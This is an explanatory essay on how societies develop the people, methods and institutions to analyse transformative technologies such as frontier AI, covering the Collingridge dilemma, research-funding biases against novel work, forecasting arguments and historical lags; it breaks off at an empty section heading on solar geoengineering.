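# How societies build the capacity to analyse transformative technologies

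## What does it take to assess a technology whose effects are not yet known?

A transformative technology is one that could change an entire economy, military balance or way of life. Nuclear weapons and the motor car qualify, but a better welding robot does not. Governments often have to decide whether to fund, restrict or prepare for such technologies before they are in wide use. Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects and the policy choices it raises, usually for a legislature or a government. Emilio Daddario, the Connecticut congressman whose 1970 bill led to the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, wanted technology assessment to cover the good and bad effects of "existing, new and developing technologies upon society", as Kunkle recounts in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (1995).

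Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Which systems qualify changes as the technology advances, so a careful study of last year's frontier systems may not describe any of today's. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, prefers the term "omni-use" to "general-purpose". The same model can help with medical research, plan deliveries or assist a weapons designer, and the user switches between these by typing a different request.

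### Analysts and analytic capacity

An analyst is someone whose paid or sustained work is to study a technology's consequences rather than build it, promote it or campaign about it. The definition depends more on the work than on the person, so an engineer who spends a year measuring whether an AI model helps novices with dangerous chemistry is doing analysis that year, even if employed by a developer. Working for a developer does raise a concern about capture, which happens when an institution's conclusions shift towards the interests of those who fund it, employ it or grant it access.

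A society's analytic capacity consists of the people, methods, evidence, institutions and audience that let it work out what a technology may do and how to respond. If any one of these is in short supply, the others can go to waste.

The most obvious shortage is of people. In the 1930s, the leading scientific authority on lead in the environment produced findings that became the basis for a "safe" exposure limit, which was wrong. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, treated the case as typical of fields that a few experts dominate. Genus and Stirling (2018) call it the "Kehoe problem" in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Officials acted on a study without a second group strong enough to check it.

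People also need methods. In the late 1940s, Wallsten writes, Americans had no framework for analysing the strategic implications of the atomic bomb, and proposals ranged from handing nuclear materials to an international authority to fighting a preventive war while the United States still had a monopoly. Those methods need evidence too. Economists and others have built formal models of an AI race in which competing teams trade safety for speed, but Wallsten objects that the models lack an empirical basis. There can also be evidence without the methods to interpret it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of evidence for governments by more than 100 experts, documents that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. On Wallsten's reading, it could not establish whether those frameworks reduce risk, because nobody has the capacity to evaluate them.

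Institutions keep the work going after the first paper. Wallsten praises a team that found OpenAI's safety policy allows the chief executive to override safety decisions, but he counts its analysis among the ad hoc efforts of small groups, which nobody has a mandate to repeat when policies change. Institutions can also close despite doing good work. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, although by Wallsten's account it had neither run out of money nor done poor research.

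An assessment also needs someone in a position to use it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that technology assessment and the related practice of environmental impact assessment have rarely informed collective decisions in advance, as their founders hoped they would, and have often drifted to easier questions or become matters of procedure. Decision-makers who lack analysts are no better off. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican who backed Daddario's bill, told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the expertise of the executive agencies.

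### Attention, advocacy and engineering

A technology can have plenty of money, engineers and press coverage but few analysts. In the early 1960s the US government was paying for a Moon programme and a growing amount of research. Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska complained in 1963 that congressional committees too often took their expert advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money". Those scientists presumably knew the engineering better than anyone else in the room, but they were also promoting it. George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, admitted that members had to take a great deal on faith.

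Advocacy is legitimate, but it is different from analysis. Collingridge saw nothing wrong with scientists arguing for particular policies, though Genus and Stirling accept this only if the scientists keep to the norms of scientific practice. An analyst who discovers that a technology is harmless can report that as a result, while the same discovery would undermine a campaigner's case against it.

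Public attention generates proposals faster than anyone evaluates them. Wallsten lists a vetoed California bill, a revoked presidential order and a series of international summits, and finds few empirical studies of whether summits, codes of conduct or safety institutes change what AI developers do. He is arguing for a new institute with about fourteen scholars and $12 million a year, so he has a reason to describe the gap as wide. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals (2026)* similarly begins with the problem that AI policy proposals have multiplied and are hard to evaluate, though it too proposes a remedy.

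### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a well-staffed group of analysts faces a problem of timing, which Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, drawing mainly on nuclear power, air and water pollution and the history of the car. While a technology is young, people can still change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, in his words, "control has become costly and slow", because users have formed habits around the technology and companies have invested in it, and both will defend it.

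One of Collingridge's examples comes from energy planning. Planners do not know how much electricity people will want. They fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast generously. The available supply technology is mostly large central power stations, so they build more of those. Electricity is then plentiful, consumers adjust, and demand climbs towards the forecast. Collingridge called this the hedging circle. Within it, energy efficiency or a system of small generators always looks like the risky choice, because planners measure error as a failure to meet the forecast demand, which the forecast helped to create.

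The example poses a harder problem for analysts than the dilemma alone. Someone who waited twenty years and compared the forecast with the record might well find the forecast accurate, but by then the record would partly reflect the decision under review.

Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights (2025)* also notes, but he did not rely on better prediction to do it. He wanted societies to keep several options open and to prefer technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he looked for them in high-rise housing, irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. An analyst can check for such features before knowing a technology's effects. Frontier AI gives mixed results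 on this test. According to Wallsten, training a frontier model takes a great deal of capital and running one costs far less, but a developer who publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) can never recall them.

Another approach is to study several possible futures at once. *The Science Fiction Science Method (2025)* describes how researchers in future studies compose scenarios and then work backwards to the actions or events that might lead to each. The scenarios rest on expert intuition, so their quality depends on the experts.

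Some people doubted that assessment could work. Larry Ruff, an economist at the University of California at San Diego, told Daddario's subcommittee that human societies were too complex for anyone to determine the effects of technology, "even in the past". He preferred to charge polluters a fee and leave the rest to the market. Assessment has since worked better than Ruff expected. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that many new technologies do harm in familiar ways. A new kind of engine, for example, still emits exhaust, and chemists know how exhaust behaves. Regulators usually acted late in such cases, but they caught up. The hardest environmental disputes arose when the harm came about in a new way, as when chemists discovered in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons, long thought benign, were destroying the ozone layer. Assessment was also hard when the harm depended on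 how people would choose to use a versatile tool, as it largely does with frontier AI.

### No cases, no discipline, no vocabulary

An aviation regulator can estimate the chance of a crash from decades of flight records, including records of faults that killed nobody. A new technology has no such history, and a short run of successes is weak evidence of safety. If a procedure has succeeded n times in a row, the highest failure rate p consistent with that record at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3/n. Even 300 successful trials therefore cannot rule out a 1-in-200 chance of failure on each trial, and with no trials, this method cannot rule out any failure rate.

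Some scientific experiments have raised this problem in an extreme form. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts how some experts feared a catastrophe from the first gene-splicing experiments in the early 1970s, and others from heavy-ion collisions in new particle accelerators. Specialists disagreed about whether the dangers deserved serious study, and comparison with better-known processes gave at best a weak upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Both lines of research went ahead and no catastrophe followed. That outcome is consistent with either sound risk assessment or luck, and nobody can rerun events to find out which.

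Even much simpler technologies raise questions that no single discipline covers. An engineer who improves a car's fuel economy can calculate the fuel saved per mile. But each mile then costs less, so people drive more, which can cancel up to a third of the saving, and the engineer cannot derive that figure from the engine. Knowledge is also scattered within organisations. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap (2026)* argues that people in different roles hold ethically relevant knowledge, so they need to exchange it. For frontier AI, Wallsten would hire economists, computer scientists, game theorists, scholars of international relations, military strategists and AI safety researchers, and have them work together for a decade or more.

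People assessing a new technology first have to agree on what their terms mean. Wallsten finds at least four meanings of "AI safety" in use: research on making systems pursue the goals their makers intend, tests for dangerous capabilities, reliability engineering for products already in service, and the design of governing institutions. A Pentagon strategist and a corporate ethics team can both endorse AI safety and have no project in common. The name of a technology can mislead in the same way. *Social Control of Technological Risks* classes artificial intelligence with nanotechnology and synthetic biology as "weakly defined technologies", where one label covers activities with quite different risks. Lawmakers who regulate by the label then end up regulating the wrong activities. When legislatures tried to ban cloning, they defined it poorly and researchers worked around the bans.

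### A worked example

Nobody can directly answer the question of what happens if AI systems can do months of research unaided, but dividing it among disciplines produces questions that people know how to start answering.

A computer scientist would first ask what "unaided" means. It might mean that a person sets the problem and reads the result, or that the system also picks the problem, and these are different machines. They would then ask about reliability, including how often a month of work ends in a correct result, in which fields and at what cost, and whether anyone can tell a correct result from one that is only plausible without redoing the month's work. Computers may be able to check results in programming or mathematics quickly, while a claim about a drug may need a trial.

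An economist would ask which parts of a project remain slow when AI speeds up the rest. Let s be the share of a project's time that AI can take over, and k the factor by which it speeds up that share. The whole project then runs faster by a factor of 1/((1 − s) + s/k). If AI does 60% of the work ten times faster, the project finishes about 2.2 times sooner. Even infinitely fast AI could not raise that figure above 2.5, because people would still have to do the remaining work, such as growing cells or building apparatus. If AI could take over 95% of the work, the limit would be 20. The result therefore depends mostly on s, which the economist must get from the computer scientist and from people who run laboratories. The formula also leaves out changes in behaviour. Firms may start more projects when research becomes cheaper, much as people drive more when driving costs less per mile.

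A lawyer would first ask who is responsible for a harmful result when no person chose the steps that led to it. Another question is whether existing rules on patents or laboratory safety assume a human researcher, and what follows if they do. A statute would need a definition that excludes ordinary software but still covers next year's model. The lawyer would also want to know what a regulator may compel a developer to disclose. One reason, given in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI (2022)*, is that developers know more about a new technology than those who govern it, and faster science would leave governments further behind.

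A strategist would ask what rival states do when they believe that such systems exist. In a security dilemma, one state's precautions look like threats to another, which responds in kind. Wallsten cites a 2024 RAND paper arguing that uncertainty about AI capabilities, and the difficulty of observing them, can make this worse. He also cites the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who doubts that technical superiority leads directly to military advantage, since that also depends on political aims and organisational competence. So the strategist needs to know how fast research results turn into usable weapons or industries, which is partly a question for economists, and whether an inspector could verify a limit on the systems, which is partly a question for computer scientists.

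Technical assessment also depends on political decisions. If governments start treating research systems as military assets, they will have reason to hide what the systems can do, and computer scientists will lose the test results that everyone else was relying on.

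## Why would a more disruptive technology attract fewer analysts?

Dividing a hard question among a computer scientist, an economist, a lawyer and a strategist achieves nothing if all four would rather study something else. On the face of it, a more disruptive technology should attract more analysts because there is more to find out, so anyone who claims that disruption drives them away has to explain how. The usual explanations are that people prefer not to know, that unusual work hurts academic careers, that the subject sounds absurd, and that nobody can sell the results. The experts who stay away may also be right to do so.

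### Avoiding bad news

*On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (Shepherd and Kay, 2012) proposes that ignorance can sustain itself. People who cannot follow an issue feel dependent on the government to handle it. Distrusting something you depend on is uncomfortable, so they trust the government more and then avoid news that might disturb that trust. The two psychologists tested parts of this chain in five studies.

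In one study, 48 Canadian undergraduates read about two obscure kinds of fusion power, either in plain language or in jargon. The jargon group understood less and trusted the responsible agencies more (6.31 versus 5.39 on a nine-point scale, a gap of 0.61 standard deviations). The effect on trust was the same size among another 46 students, who read about a biofuel. Those who read the jargon were also more willing to let politicians rather than scientists have the final say on energy.

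The study most relevant to a disruptive technology concerned oil. Its 163 American participants first rated how complicated they found managing energy resources. Some then read that the United States had 240 years of recoverable oil left, and others that it had only 40. All of them said how much they wanted to avoid learning more. Urgency by itself made no detectable difference (p = 0.46). But when the shortage was near, people who found the subject complicated wanted to avoid it more than others did, and no such link appeared when it was centuries away. Among those people, the nearer shortage raised avoidance by about 0.3 standard deviations, though this result just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.057). At most, the study shows that people who already find an urgent problem complicated avoid learning about it, not that people in general do.

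A study of 197 Americans in early 2011, after a recession, also gave a mixed result. People hurt by the recession were generally keener to read about the economy. But among those hurt badly, people who read Shepherd and Kay's description of the economy as a complex system were less willing to read articles with gloomy or vague headlines than people who read a simple description (d of about 0.35). The complex description did not put them off articles with cheerful headlines. Among people the recession had barely touched, it increased willingness to read the gloomy articles. In the last study, of 58 Canadians, the complex description increased every response in the chain, including the wish to avoid economic news (d = 0.72).

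*When government confidence undermines public involvement in modern disasters* (Shepherd and Kay, 2014) added two studies, on the economic crisis and the 2010 BP oil spill, in which people who thought the government was competent were less inclined to learn about the event. The pattern is fairly consistent across topics, but the samples are small and several of the key p-values in the 2012 paper are close to 0.05. Shepherd and Kay also acknowledge that they did not follow anyone over time, so they never observed ignorance leading to more ignorance.

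The participants were students and volunteers who had no duty to know about oil or biofuel. Analysts' salaries and reputations depend on reading gloomy articles, and they have spent years learning to understand their subject. If avoidance reduces the number of analysts, it more likely does so through their audience. A legislator or foundation trustee who finds AI baffling is in much the same position as the students faced with jargon, and may assume that somebody competent is dealing with it. Experts may do this too with questions outside their own field. An economist may assume that computer scientists have studied a question, while the computer scientists assume that economists have. Shepherd and Kay did not test this.

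### What reviewers do with unusual work

Academics who want to study a speculative technology need grants, publications and eventually a permanent post, and other academics decide whether they get them. The evidence on this point comes from professionals doing their actual jobs.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a real grant competition at an American medical school. They collected 150 short proposals on endocrine disease and randomly assigned 15 to each of 142 accomplished researchers, who scored them from 1 to 10, giving 2,130 scores in total. Applicants and reviewers did not know each other's identities. To measure novelty, the team had a librarian label each proposal with standard medical keywords, then counted the keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature.

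The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel ones (standard error 0.64), a gap of about one standard deviation of all the scores. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for the penalty. Among conventional proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. Nobody can randomly assign novelty to an idea, so the estimate relies on statistical controls, which the team had for only 689 of the scores. Boudreau and colleagues also could not rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average.

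The random assignment did show that reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, by roughly one point across the full range. This was probably because they could see more of the flaws. A proposal on a subject no reviewer knows should therefore gain a little from their ignorance. But on a simple linear reading, a proposal as novel and as remote from its reviewer as possible would still be more than a point and a half behind. That gap matters because, as Boudreau and colleagues note, the US National Institutes of Health funds fewer than one application in six, and applicants abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders turn down.

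Work on a transformative technology usually also crosses disciplines. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, examined all 18,476 proposals submitted to an Australian national scheme over five years. Applicants had to choose from 1,238 research codes and give each a percentage. The team borrowed a formula that ecologists use for the diversity of species, so that a project joining biology to art scored higher than one joining biochemistry to genetics. They then fitted the chance of funding to that score x, which runs from 0 to 1:

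chance of funding = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403x))

A proposal within a single field had about a 20.5% chance of being funded, and a maximally interdisciplinary one about 14.7%. The pattern held in nearly all fields and remained after allowing for the applicants' university or the number of investigators. Bromham and colleagues could not tell whether reviewers were biased or the proposals were weaker. A project that spans two fields takes longer to set up and is harder to explain, and a panel drawn from one field may misjudge the half from the other field.

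The funder later reported almost no gap in success rates. The Australian Research Council's *Interdisciplinary projects*, a reply to a senator's question, gave 2017 success rates of 18.5% for interdisciplinary proposals and 18.7% for all proposals. By then the council had recruited assessors with interdisciplinary experience. But it had also begun to let applicants label their own work as interdisciplinary, and 59% of the funded projects carried the label. A category that broad would hide a penalty on the few proposals that join distant fields. The reply shows that a funder can respond to such criticism, but it does not overturn the earlier result.

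Novel research also tends to be recognised late once it is published. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, followed 1,056,936 articles published in 2001 for 14 years. They called an article novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier article had paired, and highly novel if it was in the top 1% of its field on that measure. Highly novel articles had 40% higher odds than comparable conventional ones of eventually being among the most cited 1%, but were less likely to be there in their first three years. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to show an advantage. Highly novel articles also appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor, and researchers in other fields noticed them more than researchers in their own field did.

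This delay in citations hurts a young researcher on a three-year contract, because the hiring committee will meet before the citations arrive. The finding is weaker evidence about the quality of novel work in general. If editors reject weak novel papers more readily than weak conventional ones, the novel papers they publish will look better than novel work does on average.

Established researchers face a penalty if they change subject. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million US patents. According to a summary by Nature Asia (2025), the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact their new work had and the harder they found it to publish. The penalty persisted during the COVID-19 pandemic, when demand for research on the virus rose sharply. Papers on the virus had more impact than other papers, but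 their impact still fell the further researchers had moved from their previous work. An anonymous referee, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), thought the analysis neglected the benefits of moving and suggested other explanations for the penalty, including the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences. Newcomers may also do worse work at first, which would be a reason to train them rather than evidence of prejudice against them.

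None of these studies measured disruption, and a proposal can be very novel without being important, such as one to test a rare fungus on an unusual polymer. The link to transformative technology is therefore an inference. A subject with no past cases and no home discipline will tend to produce proposals that are both novel and interdisciplinary, which are the kind that struggle.

### "Too wild"

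People dismiss some claims without examining them because they sound silly. Holden Karnofsky often saw this reaction while he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for much of the research on when advanced AI might arrive. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he admits that it was his own first reaction, and he tries to turn it into an argument that someone could check. He suggests that people who call a claim "too wild" usually have in mind a simple way of looking at things that makes it very unlikely. For example, almost no start-ups become the next Google, so a founder who expects to build it starts with a low probability of success. Even if the plan is persuasive, the founder has to supply evidence strong enough to raise that probability.

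Karnofsky then applies this test to himself. In 2021 he estimated a 15% to 30% chance that this century is the most important in history. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries. If the future is as long as the past, a century picked at random has between a 1-in-1,000 and a 1-in-100,000 chance of being the most important. He replies that this century is clearly not a random one, since the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history. A more favourable way of counting still gives him only about 1 in 1,000, which he concedes is roughly a hundred times too low to support his claim without further evidence.

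Another starting point uses only the length of time that people have been trying. Suppose someone has attempted a task in each of N years and always failed, and that before the first attempt every yearly success rate seemed equally likely. Laplace's rule then gives the chance of at least one success in the next m years as

m / (N + m + 1)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success from the number of past failures. AI research began in 1956, so by 2021 it had gone 65 years without producing AI able to match humans in general, and the rule gives a 15/81, or about 19%, chance of success by 2036. After a thousand years of failure, the chance over the next 15 years would be 1.5%. The rule is too generous early on, since it gives even odds of success in the first year. An Open Philanthropy report adapted it and reached a best guess of 8% by 2036. The estimate doesn't depend on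 any claims about how AI works, and though it is far from proof, it is much too high for anyone to dismiss the subject as absurd.

Few people do this arithmetic before deciding what to study. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky complained that no field of experts studied when transformative AI would arrive. The relevant evidence was spread across computer science, neuroscience, growth economics, history and probability theory, and no job or credential covered them all. He doubted that universities would create such a field, because the work is more like forecasting an election than doing political science. He also warned against leaving the forecasts to the people who build AI, which he compared to asking oil or solar companies to forecast climate change.

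The absence of experts then becomes a reason for others to stay away. Karnofsky describes a sceptic who finds the discussion small, homogeneous and insular, and who wants to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have reached a consensus. Karnofsky agrees with the description but not with waiting, since the technology may arrive before the consensus does. Wider attention is also the best way to find out if a claim is wrong, because critics are unlikely to bother refuting one that nobody takes seriously. A field can't form if everyone waits for it to exist, so somebody has to begin more or less alone, as the strategist Bernard Brodie did with nuclear weapons in 1945.

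The last of these replies is partly convincing, but anyone with an unfounded theory could make it too. Karnofsky answers that people should examine the arguments and look for flaws, and his foundation commissioned outside reviews to do this. His account is weak evidence for a shortage of analysts, however, because it relies on his own experience and that of people he met. He does not count the economists who would have worked on AI if their colleagues had not laughed, and they would be hard to find because they would now be working on something else. The clearest parallel is geoengineering, where a taboo kept many climate scientists from a subject they were well equipped to study.

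### Who pays for the answer

Analysis of a technology is largely what economists call a public good. Once someone publishes a sound study of what an AI system could do to the labour market, every government can use it without leaving less for the others. Few governments will pay for a study they can read for free, whereas the people who build the technology can sell it.

Suppose, for example, that a researcher is choosing between two two-year projects. One is on a familiar topic and has a 60% chance of producing a good paper in time for her next job application. That paper would be worth $100,000 to her over her career. The other project is on a speculative technology and has only a 30% chance of producing a good paper in time, but the paper would be worth $120,000 because fewer people compete. Her expected private return is $60,000 from the familiar topic and $36,000 from the speculative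 one.

Now suppose the familiar project is worth $200,000 to the public. The speculative one has value only if the technology arrives, which has a 10% chance of happening. If it does arrive, the study helps governments avoid one ten-thousandth of the loss L that the technology would otherwise cause. Its expected public value is 0.1 × 0.0001 × L.

| Loss at stake (L) | Public value of speculative project | Public value of familiar project | Researcher's better choice for herself |
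| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | $10,000 | $200,000 | Familiar |
| $20 billion | $200,000 | $200,000 | Familiar |
| $100 billion | $1 million | $200,000 | Familiar |
| $10 trillion | $100 million | $200,000 | Familiar |

When the stakes are below $20 billion, she is right to leave the speculative technology alone, for the public's sake as well as her own. Above that, the public would be better off if she studied it, and increasingly so as the stakes rise, but her own incentives stay the same. In this example, an extra $24,000 would be enough to change her mind, even when the public stands to gain $100 million. So if the lack of a private return were the whole problem, funders could solve it cheaply.

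So far the example explains why the number of analysts doesn't rise with the stakes, but not why it would fall. It could fall if reviewers find the more disruptive technology harder to believe in. Her chance of success might then drop from 30% to 15%, and her return would drop to $18,000. It could also fall because a potentially lucrative technology raises the wages of people who can build it. If a company offers her $300,000 more than the university over the same two years, a grant of $24,000 will not keep her in either project.

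Fame works in the opposite direction. If the analyst could capture even a thousandth of the public value, through royalties, speaking fees or a better professorship, she would switch to the speculative project once L passed $2.4 trillion. Investors and insurers also pay to know what a technology will do, although they have reason to keep the findings to themselves. Companies that build a technology hire people to study its risks, but those people may come to serve the company's interests. Governments have long funded astronomy, which has much the same public-good problem. Because this kind of analysis is a public good, nobody should expect the market alone to supply enough analysts.

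### The case for staying away

The table depends on the assumption that the study does some good. The figure of one ten-thousandth is a guess, and multiplying it by ten trillion dollars makes it look more important without making it more accurate. If two years of work on a technology that does not yet exist would tell governments nothing useful, that figure should be zero, and so should everything in the second column.

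In *If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a related criticism of colleagues who debated the ethics of brain implants and human enhancement that nanotechnology might one day make possible. He thought their arguments tended to begin with an "if", such as a device that might some day let people communicate by thought alone, and move to a "then", such as the need to decide at once who should have it. By that point, his colleagues were treating a mere possibility as something on its way. Nordmann regarded ethical concern as a scarce resource, and philosophers who worked on imaginary implants had less time to study the nanotechnology that companies were already developing.

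His diagnosis of the slide from "if" to "then" is a useful check on anyone's reasoning, and an analyst can avoid this slide by keeping track of the probability throughout, as Karnofsky tries to. His claim about scarcity is weaker. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that a ban on speculation would rule out some of the most important ethical inquiries and leave science without guidance. An unlikely event can deserve attention if enough depends on it. New funding can also increase the number of people available to do the analysis. And under the Collingridge dilemma, analysts who wait until a technology is credible may find that it has become hard to change.

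Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make a different case against treating AI as exceptional in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the label does not mean that AI's effects will be small. They argue that a capability in a laboratory changes little until people build products around it, and that organisations then take years to reorganise their work to use those products. Factory owners gained little from electricity at first because they had put electric motors into buildings laid out for steam, and they took decades to redesign the buildings. If AI spreads in the same way, societies will have time to watch its effects and correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that make society more resilient to many kinds of trouble over policies that depend entirely on one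 forecast.

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They expect much faster adoption, partly because doctors, lawyers and officials can start using a chatbot without waiting for their employers to rebuild anything. They also expect AI to speed up AI research, whereas electric motors did not speed up the design of better motors.

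Both sides could be partly right, with fast progress in a few activities and slow change in hospitals and courts. Societies need people to study AI under either view, though the two views call for different work. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, societies need many people to measure how firms and agencies use AI, and fewer to write scenarios about machines that escape human control. If Alexander and his colleagues are right, societies need those scenarios urgently, but they also need the measurements, because those would show early on which side was right.

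### How good were the old forecasts?

Past attempts to analyse future technologies provide some evidence of whether such analysis is useful. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. The list included home computers and two-way pocket phones, but also human hibernation lasting months and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

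In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked a panel of experts to judge how the list had turned out. They considered fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, although the forecasters had called these events very likely. The panel rated about 80% of the forecasts on computing and communications as correct, but fewer than half in the other fields. Albright's explanation was that computing costs had fallen and performance had risen steadily for decades, so anyone who extended the trend could see roughly what would become affordable. Forecasters had no comparable trend to extend for hibernation.

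This counts against the view that all such work is guesswork, and it suggests where analysts should expect to do well. AI has the kind of trends Albright had in mind, in the cost of computation and in test scores. But the 80% is a poor guide to how accurate predictions about AI will be, because it comes from a small sample, one list by two men, which Albright chose already knowing the outcome. The panel also judged whether the devices arrived, which is easier to predict than their consequences. Someone who correctly foresaw the pocket phone in 1967 could still have had no idea what it would do to newspapers, friendships or schoolchildren's attention, which are the kinds of effects an analyst is supposed to study. Albright could score Kahn and Wiener only because they had written down specific items and a deadline, which people who write about the consequences of technology seldom do.

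## Does history show such a shortage, and how long does it last?

Dates also provide a rough test of whether societies are slow to analyse transformative technologies. If they generally are, there should be a long gap between the year a technology becomes a serious prospect and the year somebody has a steady job studying its consequences. The table gives those years for five technologies. In the table, a standing body is one that continues beyond a single report or conference, and the main concepts are ideas that analysts of the technology still use.

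| Technology | Serious proposal | First demonstration | Standing body | Main concepts | Years from proposal to body / concepts | Years from demonstration to body / concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | 1940 | 1945 | 1948 | 1959 | 8 / 19 | 3 / 14 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1971 | 1972 | 1974 | 1975 | 3 / 4 | 2 / 3 |
| Nanotechnology | 1959 | 1989 | 2005 | 2002 | 46 / 43 | 16 / 13 |
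| Solar geoengineering | 1965 | None at scale | 2011 | 2009 | 46 / 44 | – |
| Frontier AI | 1965 | 2020 | 2005 | 2014 | 40 / 49 | −15 / −6 |

Every date involves a choice. For nuclear weapons, the period starts when the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls told the British government that a uranium bomb was feasible. RAND, an American research organisation, became independent in 1948, and the difference between a first strike and a retaliatory second strike reached a wide readership in 1959. For recombinant DNA (genes spliced from different organisms), the period starts when Paul Berg's plan to put tumour-virus genes into a gut bacterium alarmed other biologists. The US National Institutes of Health set up an advisory committee in 1974, and biologists agreed on containment rules the following year.

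Richard Feynman proposed nanotechnology in a lecture on building things atom by atom, which IBM researchers first demonstrated in 1989. Two American university centres began studying its social effects in 2005, using the idea of assessing a technology while the research is still under way. For frontier AI, the statistician I. J. Good proposed an "ultraintelligent machine" in an essay, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 served as the demonstration. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was the standing body for studying the technology. The analytical concept was the problem of controlling a machine more capable than its makers, which Nick Bostrom set out at length in a 2014 book.

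The median wait for a standing body was 40 years from the proposal. The waits from the demonstration were 3, 2 and 16 years, while for AI the analysts came 15 years before the demonstration. Nuclear weapons were arguably the most disruptive of the five technologies, yet had one of the shortest waits. The lack of a demonstration, rather than disruption as such, seems to delay analysts.

Other reasonable choices would change the numbers a lot. Bernard Brodie was writing about deterrence by 1946, so treating it as the main nuclear concept cuts the lag from the demonstration from 14 years to one. Counting the Foresight Institute, which opened in 1986 and both promoted and studied nanotechnology, would cut the nanotechnology lag from 46 years to 27. If only groups that test frontier systems count for AI, the first date from about 2022, which makes analysts two years late rather than 15 years early.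 The 1974 committee on recombinant DNA consisted largely of biologists, some of whom worked in the field they were judging.

The larger problem is that these five technologies are in the table because they are famous. People remember Feynman's lecture because governments later spent billions on nanotechnology, while lectures that led nowhere are forgotten. The table also omits technologies that never acquired any analysts, because they have no lag to calculate, and this makes the waits look shorter than they were. Showing that disruption causes the shortage would also require a comparison group, with the same dates for a few dozen unremarkable technologies. Welding robots, for example, may also have been in use for decades before they had a standing body of analysts. The table is therefore evidence that long waits happen, but not that they are typical.

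### How long a new field takes

A larger sample exists for academic fields that try to build a technology, though not for fields that analyse one. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment, working through the Future of Humanity Institute, studied ten technology-building fields: AI, fusion power, quantum computing, RNA vaccines, solid-state batteries, genetic circuits, DNA nanotechnology, atomically precise manufacturing, meat grown from cells, and a programme to reverse ageing. They defined a field's origin year as the year someone first deliberately explored the technology. They counted a field as self-sustaining once it could attract money and people without depending on one small group or a few funders.

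Eight of the ten reached that point, after 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years, a median of 18. Atomically precise manufacturing and the anti-ageing programme had not, after 31 and 40 years. Leaving those two out would make fields look quicker than they are, so Snodin and Kinniment also used a Kaplan-Meier estimate, a method from medical statistics that keeps unfinished cases in the calculation for as long as anyone has observed them. This raises the median only slightly, to 19 years, and gives a mean of 31. About 11 of those 31 years come from the stretch between year 26 and year 63, whose length depends entirely on clean meat. They date that field from around 1950, when a Dutch enthusiast, Willem van Eelen, started work on it.

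For each field they also recorded, year by year, which of 29 conditions held, such as the existence of a prototype or of a network of researchers. Fields with fewer than about 13 of these were rarely self-sustaining, and fields with 19 or more usually were. Funders willing to risk failure had put at least $1 million a year into each of the eight successful fields before it became self-sustaining. Some of these fields took more than a decade after that to succeed, and the two unsuccessful fields also received such funding. Neither a prestigious advocate nor public enthusiasm was necessary. Unlike the other eight, the two unsuccessful fields had no prototype and faced opposition from mainstream scientists.

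Snodin and Kinniment acknowledge that they chose fields they knew or could easily read about, usually spent 10 to 20 hours on each, and had the same person judge both the conditions and the year of success, which could make the two look more closely linked than they were. In *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, they call their accounts of the causes speculative. It is also unclear how far their findings apply to analysts, who need no laboratory and can begin sooner, but have no prototype to show funders and usually nothing to sell. Two decades is a reasonable first guess for a field of analysis, but the true figure could be much shorter or longer.

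### Solar geoengineering

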